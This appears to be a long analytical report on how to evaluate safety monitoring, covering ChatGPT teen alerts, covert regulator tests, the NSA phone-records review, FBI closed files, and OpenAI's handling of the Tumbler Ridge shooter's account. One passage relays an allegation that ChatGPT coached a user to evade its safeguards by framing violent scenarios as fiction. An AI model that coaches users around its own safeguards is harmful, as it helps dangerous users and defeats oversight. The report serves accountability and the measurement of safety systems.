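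| *Safety Not Found*, November 2026 | 41% of responses harmful | Alerts missing in almost all cases |

The middle column contains most of the large samples. The evidence about monitoring comes from at most a few dozen accounts and reports, except for *Safety Not Found*, whose sample size is not in the press release.

Outsiders also see only the last step of monitoring. When no alert arrives, the software may have missed the conversation, a reviewer may have dismissed it, the case may still be waiting in a queue, or the notification may have failed to send. Each problem needs a different fix. The reporting-form test had the same limitation. The one reply CCDH received didn't identify which of the 20 reports it was answering, and OpenAI could have acted on the others without writing back.

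Fowler and OpenAI could both be right, because they cite different measures. Fowler reports that when a prompt called for crisis help, the share of answers that mentioned a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. If both figures rest on the 251 prompts the psychiatrists picked out, chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18 users over the period. But the number of displays can rise because more teenagers are using ChatGPT, or because OpenAI has identified more of its users as teenagers, even if each troubled teenager is less likely to see a hotline. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share of risky conversations in which a hotline appeared.

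### What a failure rate on planted cases means

Recall should be measured against the number of conversations that met OpenAI's own standard for an alert, so the headline figure of two alerts in 450 prompts doesn't mean a recall of 0.4%. A good system might send a parent one alert about an hour-long conversation containing 30 worrying messages, because sending 30 would make the alerts useless. The psychiatrists also thought that 199 of the prompts didn't warrant a crisis resource at all. Some of the other 251 may have warranted a helpline but not a message to the parents, which is a more drastic step, especially for a teenager who is afraid of them.

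The dozen or so new accounts are a better unit to count, but there are few of them. If 13 independent accounts produce no alerts, the true alert rate could still be as high as about 20%, which is low enough to rule out a system that usually works. But the accounts weren't fully independent, because one shared cause, such as an inactive link, could have prevented alerts on all of them.

*Fake Friend* had the opposite problem, with many responses to few prompts. Education Week (2025) reports that 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful. The responses came from only 60 prompts, according to NewsNation's *'Sycophantic' ChatGPT encourages dangerous behavior*. If ChatGPT answers the same prompt in much the same way each time, the effective sample size is closer to 60, and the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with about three for 1,200 independent responses.

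The results also depend on who grades them. When CCDH tested the reporting form, its own researchers decided what was harmful, and their definition included any information that "could enable" self-harm or an eating disorder, which might cover a page from a medical textbook. CCDH's judgement in *Fake Friend* has some independent support. The Associated Press read more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then provided detailed, personalised plans, as reported in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Common Sense Media used a stronger method, in which psychiatrists judged the prompts before seeing any answers. Common Sense Media also has mixed incentives, because it campaigns for stricter protection of children but counts OpenAI among its funders.

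A lack of realism is harder to fix. Testers tend to write plainly about suicide, while a real teenager may joke, hint or use slang, which would make the test too easy. Testers also tend to use new accounts with no past chats about homework, friends or hobbies, which may make the test too hard if the software looks for a change from someone's usual behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which error is bigger.

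A test can also mislead if the people being tested recognise the tester. In 2006 a TSA email warned airport staff around the country about possible undercover tests and described some of the people involved. Ten years later GAO reported that officers at some airports had done worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when TSA's local staff did, as one would expect if officers sometimes knew the testers. At an AI company, recognition could raise or lower the score. A company that spots test accounts could give them special care. But a reviewer might also correctly conclude that the "13-year-old" is a researcher and decide not to alert anybody. The researcher would then record a sound decision as a miss.

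Even a perfectly realistic set of test cases gives a rate only for that set. If a company's alerts never worked on new accounts and worked 60% of the time on established ones, a test that used only new accounts would give a recall of zero. The true recall would be 54% if 10% of real crises happened on new accounts, and 12% if 80% did. To estimate the rate for real users, the company needs to know what share of its real cases belongs to each type tested, which is one reason estimates of prevalence matter.

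For the same reason, *Safety Not Found* doesn't show that 41% of what ChatGPT tells children is harmful. The researchers chose subjects where a bad answer was likely and would be dangerous. If one conversation in 1,000 resembled theirs, and ChatGPT failed in 41% of those, about one conversation in 2,400 would contain such a failure. At ChatGPT's scale, that could still affect a very large number of children.

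### A test a regulator could run

A regulator has an advantage over a campaign group because it can keep a test secret for months and demand the company's records afterwards. The European Commission is the obvious candidate because it has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Act allows the Commission to request data and explanations from such services and requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit.

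The regulator would first ask the company for its written criteria for an alert. Clinicians would then write some conversations that clearly meet the criteria, some that fall just short, and some that merely look alarming, such as a pupil's essay about a suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*. The regulator would need the last group to measure false alarms. The clinicians could base the wording on conversations that young people agreed to share, so the scripts would include slang, long silences and changes of subject.

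Contractors would open 800 accounts over several months and use most of them for ordinary things like homework and football. At least a week before any activity on an account, they would confirm that it was linked to a "parent". They would then hold one conversation on each account, and half of the 800 conversations would call for an alert. With one test per account and staggered start dates, the regulator could estimate recall to within about five percentage points. It would report new and established accounts separately, with wider margins of error.

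When the test was over, the company would hand over its logs for the 800 accounts. The results for the 400 real alarms might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Stage | Cases remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 400 | – |
| Flagged by software | 320 | 80% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 160 | 50% |
| Parent alerted within an hour | 152 | 95% |

Overall recall is 38%. An outside group would know only that most of the alerts never came. With the logs, the regulator can see that reviewers are dismissing half of the true positives they receive, so the company should improve its review process before buying a better detector. The regulator could then check whether the reviewers were too strict, were too rushed, or had guessed that the accounts were fake. If they had guessed, the regulator should count those cases separately and write better scripts for the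 next test.

The regulator would publish the totals but keep the scripts secret, and it would write new ones for every round. Otherwise the company could train its detector on the old scripts and improve its score without getting better at recognising real teenagers. The regulator would also need to keep the number of planted conversations small, because reviewing them takes time away from real children. Even if the software flagged all 800, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 130 hours.

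The same design would work for scams, and for threats of violence with one extra precaution. If a tester writes that he is about to shoot someone and a reviewer believes him, the company may call the police, and armed officers could arrive at the tester's home. To prevent this, one person at the company, outside the monitoring team, would have to hold a sealed list of the test accounts and check it before the company sent any report. The design suits some other areas badly, because US law forbids tests with child abuse material, and testing safeguards against weapons requires experts who can judge the answers.

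## The NSA phone records program: checking claimed successes

A covert test can show how often a program catches planted cases, but missing one would do no harm. When a program catches a real case, someone also has to work out whether catching it made any difference. The US National Security Agency (NSA) once collected records of most Americans' phone calls to look for terrorists, and officials credited the agency's surveillance with stopping dozens of plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small agency, then reviewed the phone records cases one by one. Most of the details below come from its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

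### From one suspicious number to 400,000 others

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, expanded the FBI's power to obtain business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006, a court that meets in secret allowed the NSA to use Section 215 to collect nearly all the calling records of certain phone companies. Every day the companies sent the NSA the numbers, date, time and length of each new call, but not the conversation or the callers' names. The NSA kept the records for five years.

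Before an analyst could start a search from a phone number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable grounds for linking that number to terrorism. The search returned every number in contact with the first one, then the contacts of those numbers, then the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had been in touch with 75 others, the three steps would reach 75 numbers, then 5,625, then more than 400,000. The NSA passed the numbers it found interesting to the FBI as leads.

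The government could already ask a phone company for the records of a single suspicious number. Collecting everybody's records had three advantages. Searching the NSA's records was almost instant, while a request to a company could take days or longer. The NSA's records went back five years, while companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. And a request normally revealed only a suspect's direct contacts, so it could miss a link between two suspects who had both been in contact with the same third person. The board acknowledged these advantages and looked for cases in which any of them had mattered.

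### How "contributed to" became "thwarted"

The public learned about the program in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. Two weeks later President Obama said surveillance had averted "at least 50 threats", according to ProPublica's *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013). Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, gave Congress two examples, reported in MPR News' *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled* (2013). He said surveillance had helped thwart a plot to bomb the New York Stock Exchange, and that a phone record had led to a man in the US who was financing terrorists in Somalia.

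The NSA usually qualified its claims, but other people repeated them without the qualifications. A chart the agency declassified in July, quoted by ProPublica, described 54 occasions on which surveillance had "contributed to" the government's understanding of terrorism and, "in many cases", helped to disrupt it. WNYC Studios' *Not All Plots, Not All Thwarted* includes a recording of Congressman James Lankford describing 54 interrupted plots "here in the United States". Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, had said that only 13 of the 54 events were in the United States.

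The 54 cases also came from two programs, the phone records program and one that collected the content of foreigners' emails and phone calls abroad. The NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, told senators that the phone records had contributed in 12 cases, according to the Associated Press (2013). At a hearing in October, Alexander confirmed to Senator Patrick Leahy that not all 54 cases were plots, according to a transcript in emptywheel's *The Scandal of Lying about “Thwarted” “Plots” Started 4 Years Ago*. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Alexander said the phone database had foiled one or perhaps two plots.

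### The twelve cases

The board examined all 12 cases and sorted them into seven kinds of value. It counted some cases under more than one heading, so the numbers below add up to 17.

| What the phone records did | Cases | What the board found |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 | Useful for directing effort elsewhere |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 | Almost always matched what the FBI obtained by other means |
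| Helped to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 | Did not help to disrupt an attack |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 | The FBI might have found him anyway |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 | – |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 | – |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 | – |

Officials often cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. That September, while monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, the NSA saw someone in the United States ask him how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi found out he was being watched and gave up the plan. The one concrete result from the phone records was a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices, Adis Medunjanin. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin and didn't arrest him until January 2010, so getting his number a few days sooner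 made no apparent difference.

The stock exchange plot followed a similar pattern. Internet surveillance of an extremist in Yemen led to a man in Kansas City, and the FBI discovered that he was in touch with people in the very early stages of planning an attack. The NSA searched for their phone numbers only after that, and the results matched what the FBI had already found on its own.

The board singled out the case of Basaaly Moalin as perhaps the program's strongest success. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone in Somalia because of a connection to the terrorist group al-Shabaab, and it told the FBI that this phone was indirectly linked to one in San Diego. The FBI found that Moalin used the San Diego phone. It had investigated him before but closed the case for lack of information. This time it found that he and three other men were sending money to al-Shabaab, and a court convicted all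 four in 2013.

The NSA's lead prompted the new investigation. But the San Diego number had already come up in other FBI investigations, so agents might well have noticed it themselves. The NSA had also started from one known number in Somalia, and the government could have asked phone companies for that number's US contacts. The board acknowledged that this might have taken longer or been less likely to work. None of the four men was charged with planning an attack.

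The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made "a concrete difference in the outcome". This is fairly strong evidence because the intelligence agencies had chosen the 12 cases themselves, as successes. If the phone records had stopped an attack, the agencies would have had a strong reason to include it. According to the Cato Institute, a separate group of advisers to President Obama had similarly concluded a month earlier that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks".

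### Speed, reassurance and insurance

Three of the board's five members voted to recommend ending the program. The other two, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented in statements published with the report.

Cook thought the majority had focused too much on whether the program had stopped a specific attack. In her view, a tool also has value if it helps investigators decide whom to pursue, confirms intelligence from other sources or provides "peace of mind". She is right that these are benefits. For example, if a search finds that a bomber in Europe had no American contacts, the FBI can move its agents to another case.

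Such benefits can be measured too. For speed, an evaluator would ask how long an ordinary request would have taken and what happened in the meantime. For reassurance, the agency could record how many agents it reassigned after a search found nothing. It would also need to know how often such searches miss real contacts, since a suspect who used email or a borrowed phone could have had many American contacts who didn't appear in his calling records.

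Brand weighed the program's drawbacks against its possible future value, arguing that the records could be critical in the next large plot even if they had never been decisive before. Seven years is a short time to judge protection against rare events. A program that stopped one major attack every 20 years on average would still have about a 70% chance of stopping none in seven years.

The board replied that the program had given no warning of three attempts during those years: the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010. Those misses count against the program, but a program that detected half of all such plots would still miss all three about one time in eight.

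Brand also cited testimony that the phone records could have helped prevent the September 11 attacks. In early 2000, one of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but didn't know where he was calling from. The majority pointed out that the NSA did know the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies which American phones had been in contact with that number. A full database would have made this check easier, but an analyst would still have had to think of running it.

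The members disagreed less about the evidence than about what to do when evidence is lacking. Cook accepted that the government hadn't yet shown the program, as designed, justified its risks to privacy, but she wanted to modify it rather than end it. Brand thought the intrusion was small in practice because people looked at only a tiny fraction of the records, and she didn't want to give up a possible benefit without an adequate replacement. The majority considered the intrusion serious and thought the government had to prove that the program worked.

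### The narrower program and its 15 reports

In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and replaced it with a narrower program under the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA requested those within two steps of particular suspects. The NSA stopped using the new program in 2019, after it had cost about $100 million over four years.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the program in 2020. According to a statement published with the review, the program had produced only 15 intelligence reports, and only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The program cost nearly $7 million per report, or $50 million per report with new information. One of the two led the FBI to check on a person and take no further action. The other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

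The statement attributes part of the low yield to changes in technology since the original program began, so the 2020 figures are weak evidence about how useful phone records were in 2006. They do show why a program needs checking more than once, because it can become less useful even if the people running it do nothing wrong.

### A procedure for checking a claimed success

The board's approach to the 12 cases can be written as four steps.

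1. List every claimed success, and define what counts as one. A plot, a payment to a terrorist group and a search that found nothing are different results.
2. For each case, identify what this program alone contributed. In the subway case, the email monitoring uncovered the plot and the phone records supplied one number.
3. Check whether another source had the same information, or would have had it in time.
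4. Estimate what would have followed without the program's contribution.

OpenAI claims that its referrals disrupt plots. Suppose an AI company similarly claims that its reports to the police disrupted ten plots last year. In one of these hypothetical cases, a warehouse worker told the chatbot on Monday that he would shoot his supervisor on Friday. The company contacted the FBI on Tuesday. On Wednesday local police found a loaded rifle in the man's car and arrested him.

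According to the police file, the man's sister had called the police on Sunday because she was worried about the rifle and his anger at his supervisor, and an officer had planned to visit him on Thursday. The company didn't know this, and from its side the case looks like a life saved. But the police already knew about the man, so the company's report only brought the visit forward by a day and gave them his written plan.

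The extra day may not have mattered, since Thursday was still before Friday, but the written plan may have mattered a lot, because without it an officer might have talked briefly with the man and left. A reviewer could estimate how likely that was from earlier cases in which a relative had called the police but nobody had a written plan. If officers removed the weapon or made an arrest in eight out of ten of those cases, the company's report had perhaps a one-in-five chance of changing what the police did. Even if it did change their response, the man might never have carried out his threat. The reviewer would record that the report strengthened an existing case, not that it disrupted a plot.

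If the sister had never called, the answer to the third step would change, and the company would deserve the credit for finding him. The fourth step would still be uncertain.

After checking all ten cases, the reviewer might find that the police already knew about five of the people, that three had no weapon or serious plan, and that two were dangerous and unknown to anybody else. Identifying two dangerous people is a smaller claim than disrupting ten plots, but it would still be a better result than any the board found in seven years of phone records.

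An AI company may do better on the third step than the NSA did. The FBI had several ways to obtain a suspect's phone contacts, but if a man confides only in a chatbot, there is no other source for what he said. The Florida case falls in between, because the ex-girlfriend had screenshots but might not have taken them to the police.

Because the procedure starts from claimed successes, it can't measure recall or give credit for harm that the program prevented without anyone noticing.

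### What a reviewer needs, and who has it

The third step requires access to both agencies' files. The NSA knew what it had sent to the FBI, but the board also needed to know what the FBI already had. Its members received classified briefings and documents from both agencies and could ask follow-up questions about particular cases. Like the NSA, an AI company knows what it reported but may not know whether a relative had already contacted the police.

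Independence matters because the people who run a program usually believe in it. The board was part of the executive branch, but its members had fixed terms and no more than three of the five could come from one party. It let the agencies check the facts in its draft account of the program's effectiveness, but not its conclusions.

The board also published the results. The government reviewed the report for classified material, but the board said none of the resulting changes affected its analysis. However, the board later withheld a report about another surveillance authority at the direction of intelligence officials, according to *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order* (Herchenroeder, 2020).

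Nobody appears to have all three for AI companies' reports to the police. The European Commission probably comes closest, because it is independent of the companies, can publish its decisions and can use the Digital Services Act to demand OpenAI's data. But it has no right to see the FBI's files, so it couldn't complete the third step for an American case.

In the United States, a congressional committee can demand documents from both a company and the FBI, and can publish what it learns. In his inquiry into child abuse reports, Senator Grassley obtained and published letters from companies, but he focused on the quality of their reports, not on what would have happened without the reports. A committee is independent of the companies but not of party politics, and local police hold many of the relevant files. OpenAI could review its own referrals, but it isn't independent and would need the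 police to tell it how each case ended.

A small team can do a review like this. When the board published its report on the phone records, it had a full-time chairman, two permanent staff and four part-time members who could each work up to 60 days a year. A team of that size could examine a random sample of 50 referrals if the company and the police forces agreed to open their files. Choosing the cases at random would prevent the company from submitting only its best ones.

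## Attackers who had already been flagged: FBI files and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A review of claimed successes can't reveal the cases in which a program found a dangerous person and then closed the file. The FBI has had several such cases. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2020), by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, which oversees the bureau, examines how agents handled tips about people in the United States inspired by groups such as Islamic State. Such people had carried out more than 20 attacks since September 11, 2001, and the FBI had looked into an attacker before at least six of them.

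### Six attackers in the FBI's files

The FBI records tips in a database called Guardian. An agent can then open an assessment, a limited inquiry that needs a legitimate purpose but no particular evidence against the person. If the agent finds a link to terrorism, the FBI may open an investigation. Otherwise the agent closes the assessment.

| Attack | Attacker | FBI closed its file | Time from closing to attack |
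|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood, November 2009 | Nidal Hasan | June 2009 | Under 5 months |
| Boston Marathon, April 2013 | Tamerlan Tsarnaev | June 2011 | 22 months |
| Garland, Texas, May 2015 | Elton Simpson | November 2014 (reopened March 2015) | About 6 months |
| Orlando nightclub, June 2016 | Omar Mateen | March 2014 | 27 months |
| New York and New Jersey, September 2016 | Ahmad Rahami | September 2014 | 24 months |
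| Fort Lauderdale airport, January 2017 | Esteban Santiago | November 2016 | 5 weeks |

Some of these people may not have been planning anything when the FBI closed their files. Field offices told the auditors that an assessment reflects one point in time, and that people can turn to violence later. An attack 27 months after the file was closed is therefore much weaker evidence of a bad decision than one after five weeks.

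Later reviews did find mistakes. The agent who assessed Tsarnaev skipped some database searches, didn't interview his wife or former girlfriend, and didn't ask him about plans to travel to Russia. The inspector general couldn't tell whether these steps would have turned up anything new. The agent did set an alert for foreign travel, but the FBI took no action when Tsarnaev went to Russia. The agent may never have received the alert, and said he would have ignored it because he had closed the assessment. His supervisors thought the trip was significant and warranted more investigation.

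The FBI did refer Santiago to local police, who took him to a psychiatric hospital. He killed five people at the airport within two months of the FBI opening a file on him.

In February 2017 the FBI's deputy director wrote to field offices that Guardian had proven "extremely adept" at identifying people who later sought to carry out attacks. This was a fair assessment of its detection, but detection was only the first step in preventing attacks, and some of the people it had identified went on to kill.

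### What the FBI found in its closed files

In the same message, the deputy director ordered every field office to review all the assessments it had closed from 2014 through 2016. Staff used a questionnaire to check whether the original agent had done the basic work, such as searching databases and interviewing the subject. They concluded that 6% of the assessments needed more investigation.

The true share may have been higher. The offices that had closed the files did most of the checking, and headquarters staff rechecked a sample of at least 10%, which they could choose however they liked. One headquarters employee told the auditors he had picked "easy" and "less complex" cases. Another found problems at one office, widened his sample and flagged more files.

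About 18 months after the FBI learned of the deficient assessments, field offices still hadn't acted on nearly 40% of them. Headquarters had no formal process for checking, and learned how many were outstanding only after the auditors visited two offices and reported the problem. It then reviewed the neglected files again and decided that about two-thirds needed more work. By February 2019, agents had finished that work on 78% of those files and reopened the rest. Some of the files led to full investigations.

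The FBI had also failed to carry out earlier fixes fully. In September 2015 it made database checks and interviews mandatory, but later reviews found that field offices weren't always doing them. A 2016 study made 25 recommendations, some of them repeated from previous reviews. The FBI adopted several, including a rule that headquarters must review each closure within 15 days, but it didn't follow up with field offices on the recommendations meant for them. When the auditors asked why offices had neglected the flagged files, headquarters officials said they didn't know and saw no need to find out.

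The FBI also began to measure how often agents reopen closed assessments. A high rate could mean that agents close assessments carelessly or that they are good at going back to them, so interpreting the rate requires checking the files.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

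O’Leary (2026), a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, gives the company's version of events. In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

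OpenAI has since loosened that threshold. In the letter of February 26, it wrote that it had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, which no longer depend on a stated target, method and time. OpenAI also wrote that it would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

The letter doesn't give the date of the change. If OpenAI changed its criteria before the shooting, it may have had a rule by then that covered this user, whom it had already banned. The letter doesn't mention a search of old bans under the new criteria, which would have been similar to the FBI's review of closed files.

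OpenAI also has a system for recognising banned users who come back. It missed a second account that Van Rootselaar had used. The company discovered that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary doesn't say when Van Rootselaar opened it.

Most claims about what she wrote to ChatGPT are allegations. In September 2026, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published an account of some of the conversations, alleging that ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and taught her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as advising, "Just be clever about it." The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the *Mother Jones* article doesn't describe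 its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) says the journalist behind the report was still waiting for answers from OpenAI in late September.

If the allegation is true and the conversations took place before the ban, reviewers may have read them and taken them for fiction. If they took place later, on the second account, OpenAI's software either missed them or flagged them without anyone connecting them to a banned user.

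A court may eventually settle this. Families have sued OpenAI in California, and AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026) reported in July that a provincial government was preparing its own case. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. The company argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free speech protection as books and video games. If the court grants both requests, the public may never be able to evaluate the reviewers' decision.

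### A success by most activity measures

This case would have looked like a success in OpenAI's statistics for June 2025. The software flagged a user who later proved extremely dangerous, staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it.

| Link in the chain | What happened | What it adds to the company's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software flagged the first account | One flag |
| Review | Staff found a violation but no imminent threat | One case reviewed |
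| Referral | OpenAI didn't contact the police | Nothing |
| Ban | OpenAI closed the first account | One ban |
| Keeping the user out | OpenAI missed the second account | Nothing |
| Revisiting the decision | No known second look before the shooting | Nothing |

The counts contain every step that worked and none of those that failed.

The review may have failed because the reviewers correctly applied a rule that was too strict, or because they underestimated what they read. O'Leary implies the first by stressing the new criteria. The distinction matters because looser criteria could help only with the first problem, and better training only with the second.

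The ban took away a tool the user might have misused, but it also meant OpenAI could no longer see what she was writing on that account. A company that bans a potentially violent user without telling anyone may be giving up the only warning anybody has, which is a reason to decide whether to make a referral at the time of the ban.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police would have received it about eight months beforehand, perhaps with no target or date. They might have found weapons or arranged treatment, or they might have talked to the shooter and closed the file, as the FBI did with Tsarnaev.

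The second account is easier to learn from, because OpenAI could find out how common such accounts are. It could take a random sample of 500 users banned for violence and search for their other accounts as thoroughly as it searched for Van Rootselaar's. If it found that 100 of them had opened new accounts and its software had caught 40 of those users, the software's recall for returning users would be 40% (these numbers are invented). OpenAI promised in the letter to strengthen this system, but it can't show that it has done so without such a measurement.

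### Why the warning signs look obvious afterwards

People who know how a story ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People generally rated the ending they were given as more likely than did people who were told no ending, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know how the war ended.

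Anyone who reads the Tumbler Ridge file today knows that its author killed eight people, so a violent scene that might once have passed for bad fiction now looks like preparation for the attack. Hindsight also weakens OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account, since the people who made that judgement knew about the shooting.

A review that looks only at attackers can show which signs they had in common. However careful and fair its readers are, they also can't learn from it how many harmless people had the same signs. In this invented example, a company compares ten users who later attacked someone with 10,000 users it banned for violent content who never attacked anyone.

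| Sign in the conversations | Attackers with the sign | Harmless users with the sign | Attackers among everyone with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed scenes of violence | 8 of 10 | 4,000 of 10,000 | 0.2% |
| A named place and access to a weapon | 5 of 10 | 20 of 10,000 | 20% |

Someone who studied only the ten attackers would conclude that detailed violence was the better warning sign. If the company used that sign, it would report more than 4,000 people to catch eight attackers. With the other sign, it would report 25 people and catch five.

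The FBI's review of its closed files supplied part of the missing comparison. Even if only 6% of ordinary files had serious gaps and nearly all the attackers' files did, that difference wouldn't show that sloppy work caused the attacks, because the files weren't reviewed in the same way. Outside commissions and inspectors general closely examined some of the attackers' files, while the offices that had closed most of the ordinary files reviewed them with a questionnaire. The closer examination would have found more faults even if the work had been equally good. The public version of the audit also redacts the number of assessments, so readers can't tell whether six attacks followed 1,000 closures or 100,000, and can't calculate how often a closed file preceded an attack.

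OpenAI could test its 2025 decision more fairly by mixing the Tumbler Ridge file, exactly as it stood on the day of the ban, with 99 others from the same months, all from users it had banned for violence and not reported. Reviewers who didn't know the purpose of the exercise would decide which of the 100 to refer to the police. If they picked the Tumbler Ridge file and three others, the original reviewers probably missed something they could have seen. If they picked it along with 60 others, a rule loose enough to catch this case would refer most such users to the police. If they left it out, the original decision was probably reasonable given what the reviewers could see.

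Reviewers might recognise such a well-known case, so OpenAI would have to change identifying details or run the test on less famous cases in which a banned user later hurt someone. It would also need to find out what happened to the other 99 users, since some may have committed violence that the company never learned about.

### What a lower threshold costs

After a shooting, the obvious reform is to report more people. Suppose a company bans 10,000 users a year for violent content, and 20 of them will attack someone within a year if nobody intervenes. The table shows three possible referral thresholds, again with invented numbers.

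| Company refers | Referrals | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Others reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only users with a specific, imminent plan | 100 | 4 | 16 | 96 |
| Users who seem seriously dangerous | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Everyone banned for violence | 10,000 | 20 | 0 | 9,980 |

By moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one, the company catches six more attackers and reports 894 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or 149 for each additional attacker. By moving from the middle threshold to the loosest, it catches ten more attackers and reports 899 such people for each one. This ratio rises because the company reports the clearest cases first and because so few of the people it screens are dangerous.

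The loosest threshold may not lead the police to the most attackers. If they can properly investigate only 500 of these referrals a year and can't tell which are the most serious, they will investigate all four attackers under the strictest threshold and about five of the ten under the middle one. Under the loosest, they will investigate one in 20 referrals and so about one of the 20 attackers, although the company's own figures would show that it had reported all 20.

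Police can do some sorting, so the real decline would be less steep. But the FBI has seen something similar. Its 2016 study of Guardian found that agents had become desensitised to possible threats because so many turned out to be hoaxes, malicious accusations or reports about people with mental health problems. Tips increased again after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two warnings about the gunman. It closed the first because it found no link to terrorism, and staff on its public tip line never sent the second to a field office.

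### The civil liberties objection

Critics of lower thresholds worry about the 990 people in the middle row, some of whom told a chatbot about violent thoughts because they were afraid to tell anyone else. A report could bring armed officers to their homes. If users come to expect this, the people who most need help may stop talking about such thoughts.

The FBI may also keep information on people it no longer suspects. FBI agents told the auditors they were worried about what the bureau was doing with its large store of information on people who might become violent but whom it had no grounds to investigate. The Chicago and New York offices ran new database checks on everyone in their closed files, which went further than the FBI's lawyers had advised. The lawyers thought that permission to search for someone during an assessment doesn't automatically extend to repeating the search after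 the assessment is closed.

The inspector general replied that people do become dangerous after the FBI closes their files, and that rechecking can find some of them. The New York field office had reopened a small percentage of its closed assessments because of new information. A similar check for two other field offices had found nothing new in the 63% of files reviewed so far. The inspector general recommended that the FBI weigh the benefits of such searches against the legal and civil liberties problems and decide on a single policy, but did not conclude that the searches were lawful or worthwhile everywhere. The recommendation was still open in August 2025, according to the Department of Justice OIG.

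A chatbot company that reports a user can make a similar argument. Before it considers a referral, its staff have read the conversation and found a violation, so much of the intrusion has already happened. The police then need their own legal grounds to search or arrest anyone. Society also accepts limits on confidentiality in other settings. In many US states, therapists are allowed or required to warn others when a patient seriously threatens someone.

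The comparison with therapists is limited because a therapist has met the patient and can ask what a remark meant, whereas a reviewer at a chatbot company usually has only a transcript. A report can also harm the person reported, even though it isn't an arrest. The Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt.

Both sides have a point, and a company could narrow the disagreement by collecting data. Many people would accept the intrusion of a lower reporting threshold if police found a weapon or a serious plan in half of the extra cases, but far fewer would if police found one in a hundredth of them. The company could also offer something between a ban and a call to the police, such as putting the user in touch with a crisis worker. OpenAI has taken a step of this kind for teenagers. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates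 a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*.

### More than 200 referrals, and two news stories

In October 2026, eight months after the letter to Canada, OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals in a quarter and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, the statement doesn't disclose which countries or agencies received the reports, or how many concerned threats to a particular person and how many broader plots.

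OpenAI linked to two news stories in support, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. OpenAI chose these two cases, which are about 1% of the quarter's referrals. They show that some reports lead to police action, but not what would have happened without the reports. Showing that was the hard part of the test that the NSA's claimed successes failed.

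The claim could still be true. If only two of the 200 reports stopped a killing, OpenAI could fairly say that its referrals had made a positive difference. But it would be equally entitled to say so if 50 had, and a regulator would want to know which. To find out, it would need the following:

- The criteria in force during the quarter, the number of cases that reached the final stage of review, and the number that OpenAI decided not to refer.
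- The agency that received each report and how long the report took to reach officers who could act on it.
- For a random sample of referrals, what the police already knew about the person, what they found and what they did.
- How many of the people reported turned out to pose no threat, and what the report cost them.
- What later happened to users whose cases fell just short of a referral.
- The share of users banned for violence who had another account.

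OpenAI has the first item and could produce the last. The others depend at least partly on the police.

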